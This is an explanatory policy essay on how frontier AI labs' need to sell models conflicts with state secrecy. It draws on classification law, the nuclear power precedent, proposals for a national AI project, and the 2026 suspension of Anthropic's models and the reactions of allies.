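# Conflict between commercial deployment and state secrecy in a government-backed AI lab

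## Why a lab's need to sell collides with a state's wish to withhold

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The leading American examples, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell access to their models. A government may want to keep the strongest models, or something a lab has learned while building them, away from rival states and criminals, which is hard while anyone with a credit card can use the models. Withholding means keeping a capability, model or finding from the market, from publication or both, for reasons of state. A government-backed lab is a privately owned developer that depends on a state for money, computing power, contracts, security or permission to operate. The conflict is sharpest there because the lab can hardly ignore the state's wishes or stop selling.

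The US government built the atomic bomb in the wartime Manhattan Project and let private firms into nuclear power about a decade later, with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from a Washington security think tank, contrasts this with AI, where private firms lead while the capabilities and their risks are still being discovered. A state that wants secrecy must therefore ask a company to hold back a product that the company has already paid to make.

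### How a frontier lab pays its way

To train a model, a lab has to buy computing power before it has anything to sell, so it raises money from investors based on forecast sales. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model does well at its tasks. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The lab typically keeps the weights of its best models to itself and sells access to the models. People subscribe to an app such as ChatGPT, and companies connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API) and pay for what they use. The revenue helps to pay for the next model, which usually costs far more.

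Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put invented round numbers on this cycle in a 2025 episode of the podcast Cheeky Pint:

| Year | Revenue from the previous model | Spending on the next model | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $100 million | –$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | –$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | –$8 billion |

The company's losses grow every year, yet each model brings in twice what it cost to train (Amodei excluded the cost of running it). If the state had blocked sales of the model that cost $1 billion to train, the lab would have needed $10 billion from investors in 2025 instead of $8 billion, and would have had no new sales to show them.

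Real models may do less well than Amodei's. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI took in about $6 billion from August to December 2025, while GPT-5 was its leading model, and spent about $4 billion on the computing power to serve its users. That left about $2 billion, well short of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before the launch. The figures are educated guesses from press reports, and the four-month window is somewhat arbitrary, though a longer one would raise the cost. Competition shortened the time GPT-5 had to earn money, as Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook it within three months. The paper compares frontier models to infrastructure that loses its value fast, but allows that other models may last longer than GPT-5 did. If the comparison is right, a delay of a few months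 could cost a lab much of what an outright ban would.

Releasing a model also shows progress, which attracts customers and helps the lab raise its next funding round, even if the model itself loses money. Fortune (2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI as trading a flurry of releases to win business customers and justify their valuations. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) attributed Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals', though he also mentioned a claim that the season was to blame. Labs have little margin for error because they commit to computing power well before the revenue arrives. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Amodei had told an interviewer that even a slight miscalculation could sink his company.

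Publication helps a lab recruit, because researchers build careers on published results, and a striking result advertises the lab before there is anything to buy. In the summer of 2025, for example, the public knew that an OpenAI model had reached gold-medal level in the leading mathematics competition months before its release. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), which gives this example, also warns that strict security, such as networks cut off from the outside world, can slow development and deter talented people used to Silicon Valley's open culture.

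Labs do not always want to sell. Every major model spends months inside the company for testing and refinement before release, and a lab whose model speeds up its own research has good reason not to share it with competitors. But a lab that withholds a model for its own advantage can choose when to release it and can change its mind, while it may be unable to do either if it withholds the model at a state's request.

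### What a state may want to withhold

Selling and secrecy conflict least over the model's weights. Customers who use an app or an API send text and get text back, while the weights stay in the lab. The lab and the state both want to prevent theft of the weights, so a lab that sells only access can protect them and still do business. But a rival can acquire part of the model's ability without the weights by training its own model on the outputs, a technique called distillation.

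Training methods leave the lab in papers, in conversation and with employees who change jobs. They can also be stolen, as in 2023, when a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. Keeping methods secret does little direct harm to sales, but it makes publishing and hiring harder. US law adds to the difficulty by treating the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". Where that rule applied, a lab could break it by describing its methods to its own foreign engineers.

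The conflict is direct when a state wants to withhold a particular ability, such as finding software flaws or breaking codes, because customers get that ability by using the model. A lab can train the model to refuse certain requests, but CNAS says such safeguards are imperfect and can be circumvented. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release after the model found a dangerous number of previously unknown software flaws.

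Once someone writes down a scientific result, others can learn it without access to the model that found it. If a model finds a way to break a widely used cipher, the method may fit on a few pages, and anyone who reads them will have it. Securing the lab's computers also doesn't prevent rediscovery, in which others independently reach a capability or finding that someone has withheld.

The existence of a capability may be worth hiding too, because a rival who knows that something is possible knows where to spend. Keeping this secret is the hardest to reconcile with commerce, because launching a product reveals the capability, publishing a benchmark score implies it, and investors want to hear about it before they invest.

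A state also has reasons to share AI. CNAS lists three US security interests: spreading the benefits of AI while limiting misuse, ensuring that AI systems behave as intended, and staying ahead of competitors such as China. These interests can conflict. Hospitals and banks need strong tools to defend themselves, and foreign customers who build on American models give Washington influence that it would lose if they bought Chinese ones.

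### How far a lab can be government-backed

State backing varies in degree. At the low end, the government is one customer among many. Amodei said on Cheeky Pint that Anthropic's defense and intelligence contract, with a ceiling of $200 million, had taken about ten times the effort of earning the same sum from a coding startup. A lab may rely more heavily on the state for protection. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a RAND finding that without government help, companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing weights. Part-ownership would go further. According to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to a US sovereign fund. At the high end, the state would combine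 frontier development into a single project under its direct control. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept defense contracts, might allow something close to this without formal nationalization, though the feasibility is contested.

No US frontier lab is a state project. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, offers about 801 million new shares to the public and gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Less than three weeks earlier, Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) was still calling for a state takeover of the labs, which R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes. Nobody can therefore observe the conflict in its pure form, and the evidence comes from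 partial cases, mainly the 2026 disputes between Washington and the labs, and from older technologies that states tried to withhold: nuclear energy, laser fusion, cryptography and satellite imagery.

### Three proposed remedies

Classified information is legally marked as secret, and only people with a security clearance may hold it. The United States has stronger rules for particular fields. Restricted Data, its category for nuclear weapons and nuclear energy information, is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. A secrecy order bars an inventor from disclosing an invention described in a patent application. If a model were classified, the lab would lose every customer without a clearance.

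An exclusivity clause in a contract gives one customer sole or first use of a product for a set period or a particular purpose. The state would buy a head start, and the lab could sell to others afterwards or for other uses. But the clause binds only those who sign it, so a rival lab with a similar model could go on selling.

A state can compensate a lab by paying for the sales it prevents. The US Constitution requires just compensation for a taking, which may be a seizure of private property or a sufficiently severe restriction on it. A state could also agree on a price with the lab. But a model is hard to value when it has never been on sale, may have only months of commercial life, and was supposed to attract the money for its successor.

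### An invented example

Fenwick, a hypothetical lab, has raised $5 billion on a forecast that its next model will go on sale in April. It rents computing power from a cloud company, takes advice from government specialists on keeping intruders out, and earns a small part of its revenue from a defense contract. Training ends in January. When employees test the model in February, it finds serious flaws in a popular web browser and in software that hospitals use, and it writes programs that exploit them. This ability came with the model's general programming skill, without any training for that purpose.

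Fenwick's chief executive wants to launch in April with a filter that refuses requests for help with attacks. The investors want the same date because the next round of fundraising depends on it. The researchers would accept a delay while the software makers repair the flaws, but want to publish afterwards how the model acquired the skill. The software makers want the list of flaws today. Hospital security teams want the model itself before attackers get a similar one.

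Officials within the government want different things. Intelligence officers see an unrepaired browser flaw as a way into foreign computers, and would prefer that Fenwick not even disclose that such a model exists. Cyber defense officials want hospitals, banks and utilities to have the model early. Procurement officers propose a year of exclusive government use, and Fenwick's lawyers ask what the government would pay for the lost sales.

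The US government has a procedure for such a case. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells agencies to build a classified test of cyber capability, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, the developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the two sides can choose together. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. This is a form of staged access, in which the state and chosen partners get a model first, and the public gets it later or in a weaker version.

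If Fenwick's model sold for only as long as GPT-5 did, a 30-day delay would take up about a quarter of that time. The cost could be much lower, since Fenwick would still earn money from its older model and the government could run its tests alongside Fenwick's own. AI Frontiers values the delay as an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders repair weaknesses before attackers can use a public model to find them. Yet Fenwick could not count on the government to stop at a voluntary 30-day delay. After two Anthropic models were suspended in June 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) told investors in its headline that the government could shut the product down. Neither Fenwick nor the government knows whether a rival will finish a model with the same ability in May.

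### Three views and five questions

People who favor a classified project would put the strongest systems behind security clearances, with the state directing their use. Advocates of open sale would let labs sell widely and keep little secret. Supporters of staged access would give the state the first look and the market a later or weaker version. The three camps weigh liberty, profit and security differently, but they also disagree about facts:

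1. Can a lab sell a model and still withhold one of its capabilities? Staged access with a weaker public version depends on it.
2. How long does a withheld capability stay exclusive before rediscovery, and what does the silence cost in unrepaired flaws and lost research?
3. Do exclusivity clauses hold once the lab has a better offer or the state wants more than it bought?
4. Would compensation make the lab and its investors whole, when part of a model's value lies in the customers and capital it attracts for the next one?
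5. Who would pay for frontier AI if the state stopped the sales?

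## The case for placing the strongest systems inside a classified project

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had fired, drew wide attention to the idea of a national project for the strongest AI models with *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. In the essay "IV. The Project", he predicts that the US government will be running some form of project by 2027 or 2028, because "no startup can handle superintelligence".

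### From military value to an end of sales

The argument has five steps:

1. Superintelligence will decide conflicts between states, and a lead of a few months may be enough.
2. Rival states will try to steal it, and a lead lasts only as long as the secrets do.
3. No company can keep out a determined state by itself.
4. The government must therefore guard the work much as it guards nuclear weapons.
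5. Work under that kind of guard cannot also be on general sale.

The case for a classified project depends heavily on a forecast of AI's military value. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make the whole US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and fears superhuman hacking, new biological weapons and drone swarms that could destroy nuclear forces before they launch. If AI gave a state only an ordinary advantage, like a better fighter jet, the state could buy it from a company that also sold other products.

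*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) offers the most evidence on theft. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. A former OpenAI researcher described two security holes that together would let someone access and copy some of the company's most sensitive secrets, and said the holes stayed open for months after staff reported them. Methods are even easier to steal. Researchers told the Harrises that a single insight could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes.

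Most of these witnesses are anonymous and the published text has many redactions, so outsiders cannot check its most serious claim, that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. The claim about methods has more public evidence behind it. The Chinese lab DeepSeek published three fairly simple techniques that, according to the Harrises, made its training more than ten times as efficient. But this example also weakens the case for secrecy, because secrecy doesn't stop other labs from discovering the same techniques themselves.

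To stop a state from stealing model weights, Harris and Harris adopt a standard from a 2024 study that includes a completely isolated network and hardware with most of its communications disabled. The data center would also need protection from physical attack. A former special forces operator estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of a data center, and that data center's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. If the project then had to move to a less secure building, its weights would be easier to steal. Aschenbrenner adds that only the state can supply the intelligence on foreign plans, staff vetting and physical protection that such a site needs.

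Even so, the government could not hide the project's existence. Everyone the Harrises consulted about this agreed that a large enough cluster of AI chips would use too much energy to conceal. They expect China to respond by speeding up its own work and trying to disrupt the American effort.

The argument so far supports guarding the labs. Ending their sales needs further support, since customers can use a model without ever holding its weights. The security measures provide some, because a computer on a completely isolated network cannot answer customers over the internet. Computing power is another reason. Situational Awareness calls for a project that uses every available AI chip, and chips that are serving customers cannot also be training the next model. The most direct reason would be that the model's abilities are themselves a weapon, so selling it arms anyone who buys or distills it.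 This is persuasive for a model that can break into power grids but hardly at all for one that is only better at drafting contracts, and a general-purpose model may do both.

### What the proposals leave to the market

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) contains the best-known official call for a national project, but its proposal leaves the market almost untouched. It recommends a "Manhattan Project-like program" to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that equals or exceeds people at every kind of thinking. Congress created the commission to study the security implications of trade with China. All 12 members approved the report, which lists the program first among its ten key recommendations.

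Under the proposal, Congress would fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The defense secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in US defense purchasing, so suppliers would have to fill those orders before others. The recommendation contains nothing about secrecy, sales or the companies' owners. Martina and Tong (2024), reporting for Reuters, noted that the commission gave no specific investment strategies. Despite the reference to the Manhattan Project, a lab could take one of these contracts and still sell the resulting model. A lab without a contract might have to wait longer for its chips.

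Aschenbrenner envisions a more thorough change, though not necessarily literal nationalization. Cloud companies, labs and the government would form a joint venture, and the labs would merge into it more or less voluntarily. Their relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. Military uses would stay with the state, and companies could pursue civilian ones once the "initial peril" had passed. His model is again Boeing, which built bombers with the military and then used the technology in its 707 airliner.

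Situational Awareness gives no date for the end of the peril, and it leaves open what the owners of the merged labs would receive and what would happen to the products already on sale. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner expects open models, whose weights anyone can download, to keep a role while lagging a couple of years behind the frontier, which is a long time in such a fast-moving market. He stresses that his main claim is a prediction. Even if Washington takes over the labs, that won't show that the takeover was justified or fair to their owners.

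Harris and Harris go furthest in accommodating commercial interests. Investors have already paid for the companies and equipment that a project would need, and the government would struggle to replace their money. The project would therefore share with them the profits from any model it knows "can be sold securely". The shares could be based on the labs' market values at the time of a merger. The Harrises also want an economic "offramp" to bring the project's inventions to ordinary Americans, but they leave its design open and set no test for a secure sale. Investors would receive money from a product only if the project's security officials approved it.

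Hastings-Woodhouse asks how a centralized AI project could be made safer, without taking a position on whether to centralize development. One advantage of centralizing would be a single set of thresholds for pausing work, which no competitor could undercut. Before each major stage, technical teams would have to persuade an expert board that it was safe to continue. The stages cover initial training, use inside the project and wider access to its systems, but not public release. Hastings-Woodhouse does not discuss products, revenue or owners.

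But Hastings-Woodhouse describes a way to close the market to new frontier models without classifying anything. Under a literal reading of the Defense Production Act, the government might take up so much computing power that nobody outside the project could train one. Labs could still sell their existing models as long as anyone wanted them.

### When the state can classify a private model

The case of Fenwick, the invented lab whose new model finds serious software flaws, shows how far classification reaches. The general rules come from the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). A president can amend or replace such an order without Congress, as Barack Obama did when he replaced a 1995 order with this one, so what follows applies only while the 2009 text remains in force.

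An official may classify information only if it belongs to a listed category and the official can describe how its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The government must also own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. Fenwick's model probably meets the first two conditions, because the categories include the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure. It fails the third, because investors paid for the model and Fenwick trained it for the market. The small defense contract matters only if the government ordered this model under it.

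The government can, however, classify what it produces itself, such as the cyber test under Executive Order 14409. It could perhaps also keep Fenwick's results on that test secret while the model was on sale.

To classify the model, the state could buy it, pay for its development or take control of it. Aschenbrenner's joint venture might well be enough. Government contractors and grantees must already protect anything they produce that they believe needs classification, and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. The harder cases depend on the meaning of "control", which the White House order does not define. If Fenwick handed over a copy of the weights for testing, that copy would arguably be under government control. It would be much harder to argue this about the copy Fenwick uses to serve its customers.

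State backing makes a lab's work easier to classify. A lab that wants to keep selling its main models has a reason to refuse government money for them, or at least to keep government-funded work separate.

The order also bars officials from classifying eligible information to restrain competition, and requires them to leave it unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need. Basic research is exempt unless it clearly relates to national security. Fenwick could challenge a decision and appeal to an interagency panel, but the order gives the company no rights it could enforce in court. The time limits would not help Fenwick much either, because a frontier model may have only months to earn back its cost. Officials normally set declassification for ten years ahead or less, and may extend that to 25.

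### Secret from birth

Congress wrote a much broader rule for nuclear information. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 it created a category called Restricted Data, which it kept in the 1954 Act, and information can fall into that category without any link to the government.

| | Executive Order 13526 | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Several categories, including science and technology that relate to national security | Nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material and its use to generate energy |
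| Link to the government | Ownership, production or control | None |
| Start of secrecy | An official's decision | The moment the information exists |
| End of secrecy | A set date or event, with narrow exceptions | No set date; the government must declassify it |
| Who can change the rule | The president | Congress |

In 2001 the Department of Energy applied the rule to privately generated information about a laser process for enriching uranium, which the Australian company Silex Systems had developed. Silex still licensed the process to General Electric in 2006, with the US government's approval. But selling to a single industrial partner that can work under nuclear security rules is very different from selling to the public.

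The courts have never settled whether the Constitution allows Congress to make private ideas secret as soon as they arise. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, although its author said it drew on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on it.

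Congress could try to write an equivalent law for AI, but it would have trouble defining what the law covers. Nuclear law covers a few materials and their uses, while a frontier model is made from chips, text and mathematics that are in use everywhere. If the law covered all information about training powerful models, it would apply to university courses and published papers. If it covered only dangerous abilities, a lab like Fenwick might not know that its model was secret until it had raised the money, trained the model and tested it.

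### What secrecy would do inside the lab

Suppose the state gains control of Fenwick's model and classifies it. Keeping the weights secret would be the simplest part, because Fenwick never meant to sell them. But running the model on an isolated network would end its API business. Officials could instead approve a guarded connection that lets through only questions and answers. This would be less secure than the Harrises want, but it might preserve the API business.

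The classification could also spread to other models. Under the White House order, anyone who restates classified information or generates it in a new form must carry the classification forward. This rule arguably covers both a successor built from the secret model's weights and a smaller, weaker distilled version, which is what a lab would most naturally offer the public. Officials might have to review each of these models before Fenwick could sell it.

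Training methods are harder to isolate, because Fenwick uses the same ones for the models it sells. Officials would have to write a classification guide, which tells staff what parts of a subject are secret. They might prefer to cover only how the model learned to attack software. But that skill came with general programming ability, so there is no separate method to classify. If the guide covered the general methods, Fenwick could no longer publish them or use them in an ordinary data center.

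The order requires officials to mark classified documents and show which portions are secret. This procedure was designed for people handling papers, and a popular model produces far more answers than anyone could review. Officials would have to trust an automatic filter or treat every answer as secret. If they treated every answer as secret, Fenwick could not sell to customers just because they had clearances. The order also requires recipients to have a need to know connected with a governmental function, so a bank whose staff all had clearances would not qualify if it only wanted help with loan applications.

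Secrecy would also make the browser harder to repair. The programmers who maintain it would need permission to receive classified information before they could learn about the flaw. Once they published the repair, anyone could compare the old and new versions and work out what had been wrong.

Staffing may be the hardest part of moving the strongest systems into a classified project. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at frontier labs were born abroad and that many employees were Chinese nationals. People who are not US citizens can normally get only limited access to classified information, though foreign-born citizens can get clearances. Harris and Harris would expand an existing program that helps US national laboratories hire foreigners, and speed up vetting with private background checks. They would also monitor employees closely, including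 by reviewing their personal phones.

Proponents accept that placing the strongest systems inside a classified project would slow research and that the project would lose some able people. They also suspect that many of the best researchers would join anyway, because those researchers see the work as a calling. That is plausible for people who believe they are building the most important technology in history, though nobody has tested it at the scale of a whole lab. The government's recruiting is not encouraging. By June 2026, a federal program to hire technical talent had brought in ten people since its launch in December, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

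Fenwick's cleared employees would work on the strongest model, while the others would sell older models and could not tell customers or investors what was coming next.

### How nuclear power left the state monopoly

Advocates of a national project often point to nuclear energy, which began in secret and later became a private industry. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it ownership of all fissionable material (the fuel for bombs and reactors) and of nearly every plant that could produce it. Companies such as General Electric and Union Carbide ran plants for the Commission as contractors, but they could not build power reactors as their own business.

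Companies complained that secrecy kept them from finding out whether nuclear power could be profitable. A utility could not judge the cost of a reactor without seeing the designs. It also could not own the reactor or the fuel, and patents were restricted. In 1951 the Commission let several teams of utilities and manufacturers study secret reactor data. The teams concluded that power reactors were technically possible but would not be profitable unless the government also bought the plutonium the reactors produced. Secrecy was therefore only one of the obstacles to commercial nuclear power.

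The 1954 Act allowed private companies to own reactors under license, while the government kept ownership of the fuel for another decade. The Act left the Restricted Data category in place, but the Commission opened much of this information to industry through access permits. To read secret material on civilian reactors, a company had to show that it could use the information in its business and get security clearances for its staff. A commercial purpose was a good enough reason for access under the permits, unlike under the need-to-know rule in the 2009 order. The Commission also declassified a large amount of reactor science, notably for an international conference in Geneva in 1955, so companies came to depend less on the permits.

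The compromise worked partly because households could buy nuclear electricity without learning anything about reactor design, and could not use the electricity to make a bomb. The people who needed secret data worked for a manageable number of utilities and manufacturers, so the Commission could vet them. It could also inspect reactors, account for the fuel, and keep bomb designs secret while releasing reactor designs.

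Foreign competition also weakened the case for secrecy. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949, and by 1954 both it and Britain were building power reactors. Continued secrecy protected less than it had in 1946 and risked leaving American companies behind in a new export market.

The chips that train and run AI models are a rough counterpart to nuclear fuel. Because they are physical objects, a government could license large collections of them. This would give it some control over who builds the next frontier model, but little over what customers do with a model already on sale. A customer who asks Fenwick's model to check a program for flaws receives the ability that the state wants to withhold. Boeing didn't face this difficulty with its airliners, because it could sell a passenger jet without selling a bomber. The nuclear compromise can work for a general-purpose model only if the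 lab can separate the model's dangerous abilities from its ordinary ones, or if it sells only to state-approved customers.

The nuclear industry was also able to wait. The first full-scale American nuclear power station, whose reactor the government owned, opened in 1957. The first privately financed one followed in 1960, 14 years after the original Act. Utilities kept selling electricity from coal in the meantime, but a lab that had to wait for the "initial peril" to end would have only its older models to sell.

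## The case for selling widely and keeping little secret

People who favor selling advanced AI widely expect it to resemble electricity, which most benefited the countries that found the most uses for it. If they are right, a state that keeps its best models from its own companies and allies loses most of what the models are worth. The case for a classified project depends instead on a forecast that advanced AI will decide wars. Supporters of wide sale also think it makes a country safer, for reasons that could hold even if AI's military value turned out to be large.

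### An Apollo program for AI

*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) proposes a national program on this basis. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at the research institute RAND, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They were responding to a proposal the U.S.-China commission had made five months earlier, and they prefer Apollo to the Manhattan Project as an example. Apollo was public and civilian-led, and its guidance and propulsion technology had both civilian and military uses, whereas the Manhattan Project was a secret military effort to build one weapon. Each program cost about 0.4% of US economic output a year, which would be about $100 billion today.

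Their main reason is that countries gain power from a technology by spreading it through the economy, an idea they take from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. A race to build the biggest project might also favor China, which is adding power generation much faster than the United States. And they fear that secrecy would make the public distrust AI, as they believe it did with nuclear power. By their count, nuclear power has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, but people still associate it with the bomb. This comparison omits that companies doubted from the start that power reactors would be profitable.

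The program would pay for AI education, for local offices that help small businesses adopt AI, and for research that companies neglect. It would also keep some secrecy. Chessen and Martell expect that a model could cost $100 billion to train by 2027, and they want to protect such models from theft. They also want the government to work with companies on testing for security threats. A lab could accept all of this, since it already guards its weights and would keep its customers. But the plan has no rule for a model like Fenwick's, which is found to be dangerous shortly before it is due to go on sale. Apollo offers little guidance here, because its rockets were never meant for sale to the public.

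### Defenders and outside testers

A tool that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that Mozilla fixed 271 bugs in a single release of its Firefox browser after Anthropic gave it early access to Mythos Preview. This is good evidence that defenders benefit from the strongest models, but weaker evidence for open sale, because Mozilla got the model as a chosen partner while the public could not buy it.

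Open sale reaches defenders nobody would think to select. Suppose two volunteers maintain a small program that hospitals use to open scanned documents. They can pay a few dollars to check their code with Fenwick if it launches in April. But they will probably have to wait if officials and the lab choose the first users together, even though an attacker who breaks their program gets into the hospitals that use it.

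Access alone doesn't fix flaws, however. By late May 2026 Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws across 281 open-source projects, and the projects had patched 97 of them, about 6%. Most of the flaws were not working exploits. Krikorian concludes that there are too few people to sort and fix flaws, and argues that the models can help. They can, but until a flaw is fixed, another customer may find it and use it.

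A restriction may also stop the wrong people. R Street points out that a user can disguise a foreign location with a commercial VPN, and that an American can forward a model's answers to anyone. In *The Anthropic episode*, the legal scholar Théodore Christakis adds that a ban on foreign nationals lets American criminals keep access but shuts out a French engineer who protects a power grid. These are good arguments against selecting customers by nationality, but they are weaker against a rule that would admit people according to their work.

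Wide use can also reveal faults in the model. Anthropic built Fable 5 to be a version of Mythos 5 that was safe enough for general use. According to Christakis, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers attacked its safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. Three days after the launch, the US government acted on a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around the safeguards. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and has a large security staff, so it is not a typical customer. Still, the earlier testers had presumably either missed the method or thought it too minor to delay the launch.

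A lab that serves a model from its own computers can fix a fault once for everybody, but only if users report what they find. If the government responds to a report by switching the model off, a company that depends on the model has a reason not to report faults.

### Allies who buy American

The Trump administration adopted the argument about allies as policy in July 2025. Its AI Action Plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls for exporting American hardware, models, software and standards to every country willing to join an American alliance. It describes failing to meet these countries' demand as "an unforced error", because they would turn to rivals. An executive order signed the same day, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025), presents worldwide adoption of American AI as a way to strengthen ties with allies. The government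 would support selected export packages with loans and guarantees, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025).

This reversed the approach of the previous administration, which had proposed worldwide rules on access to computing power in January 2025. The proposal provoked a backlash from allies and partners (CNAS, 2025).

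Selling widely gives Washington leverage by making other countries dependent on American models. A health service that builds its records system around one would have to rewrite software and retrain staff to leave, so its government would be more reluctant to quarrel with Washington than one that never bought the model. But the leverage comes from the supplier's power to withdraw access, and customers who see that power used learn to avoid the product. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School told Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, that unilateral control might give Washington more leverage in the short term but encourage allies to reduce their dependence later.

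The plan is also less open than its export chapter suggests. It calls for strong controls on sensitive technology, for allies to adopt the same controls, and for government testers to examine frontier models for cyber and weapons risks. The export packages must also comply with export controls, so Washington kept the legal power to interrupt the steady supply it promised its allies.

### What foreign buyers did after the suspension

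On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. The government had lifted the controls by July 1, but Anthropic said in a statement carried by MLex (2026) that it was initially cleared to release Mythos 5 only to US organizations. In the meantime, OpenAI had limited the first release of a new model to the United States, according to the headline of AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). Foreign customers therefore could not attribute the risk of being denied access solely to Anthropic's disputes with Washington.

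Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that such denial drives buyers to Chinese models. Alvin Graylin studies the digital economy at Stanford, and Jon Rosenwasser was chief financial officer of the US intelligence community. They first cite the timing of competitors' announcements. The day after the order, the Chinese lab Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open model and advertised access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government then published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese lab Sakana promoted a model as free of export-control risk. Training a frontier model takes much longer than a day, so the suspension can explain how these models were advertised but is unlikely to explain why they were built.

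They also cite OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Chinese open models went from under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. But much of that growth must have come before June, and OpenRouter's users can switch models more easily than a bank or a ministry can. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have also built national models on Qwen, which shows that America's partners will use Chinese technology, but not that they do so because they fear being cut off.

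France made the most concrete decisions. On June 16 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced €655 million of new public investment in AI, saying that France should not depend on partners who can cut off access. The government would also give one million civil servants a chatbot that runs on models from the French lab Mistral, at a cost of about €700,000, according to Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* (2026). That is less than one euro per person. 10,000 officials had already tried the chatbot, so the project began before the suspension.

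The French domestic intelligence agency said it would replace the American data company Palantir with a French supplier, ChapsVision. Palantir had announced a three-year renewal of its contract only in December, according to ICT Business' *France Scraps AI Deal with Palantir in Sovereignty Push*. The contract stays in force for now. Lecornu's office said that ending it at once would leave a gap in national security work, according to AFP's *French spies drop AI giant Palantir over US overreliance fears* (2026). A customer may need years to leave a supplier, and the supplier can lose future sales long before its revenue falls.

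Other moves away from American suppliers had begun earlier. Germany, France and the Netherlands had taken Microsoft off some public systems, and the European Commission had proposed a technological sovereignty package on June 3. Nolan reports that the package would apply a strong European sovereignty standard to only about 10% of cloud contracts. *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the Canadian AI company described a "huge" number of inquiries, but these may not lead to contracts.

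Allies also tried to regain access to the American models. Five days after the order, G7 leaders at Évian discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would exempt allies from the block (Clubic, 2026, *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*). They had few alternatives. Mistral is Europe's main one, but its models trail those of the leading American labs and some Chinese ones, and it depends partly on American chips and cloud services (Nolan, 2026, *Europe's AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*). In July, Microsoft agreed to put billions of dollars into computing capacity for Mistral in Europe (Hsiao, 2026, *Microsoft's multibillion-dollar Mistral deal gives regulated industries European alternative to US-controlled AI*).

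Anthropic's sales show no sign that customers are leaving in large numbers. Its revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter, though growth slowed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Because the total is worldwide, growth at home could hide losses abroad, and the slowdown could have other causes, including stronger rivals.

Washington may not have meant to single out foreigners. Christakis thinks officials wanted the models off for everyone and used export law, which works by nationality, because it was the fastest tool they had. The evidence seems to favor this reading, but it would comfort a foreign buyer very little, since a hospital that loses its software has the same problem whatever the motive. In *Dependence Day?*, the French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, called the suspension a "kill switch" made real. But Christakis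 warns Europeans against giving up the models, because their banks and hospitals would lose one of the best tools for finding flaws before attackers do.

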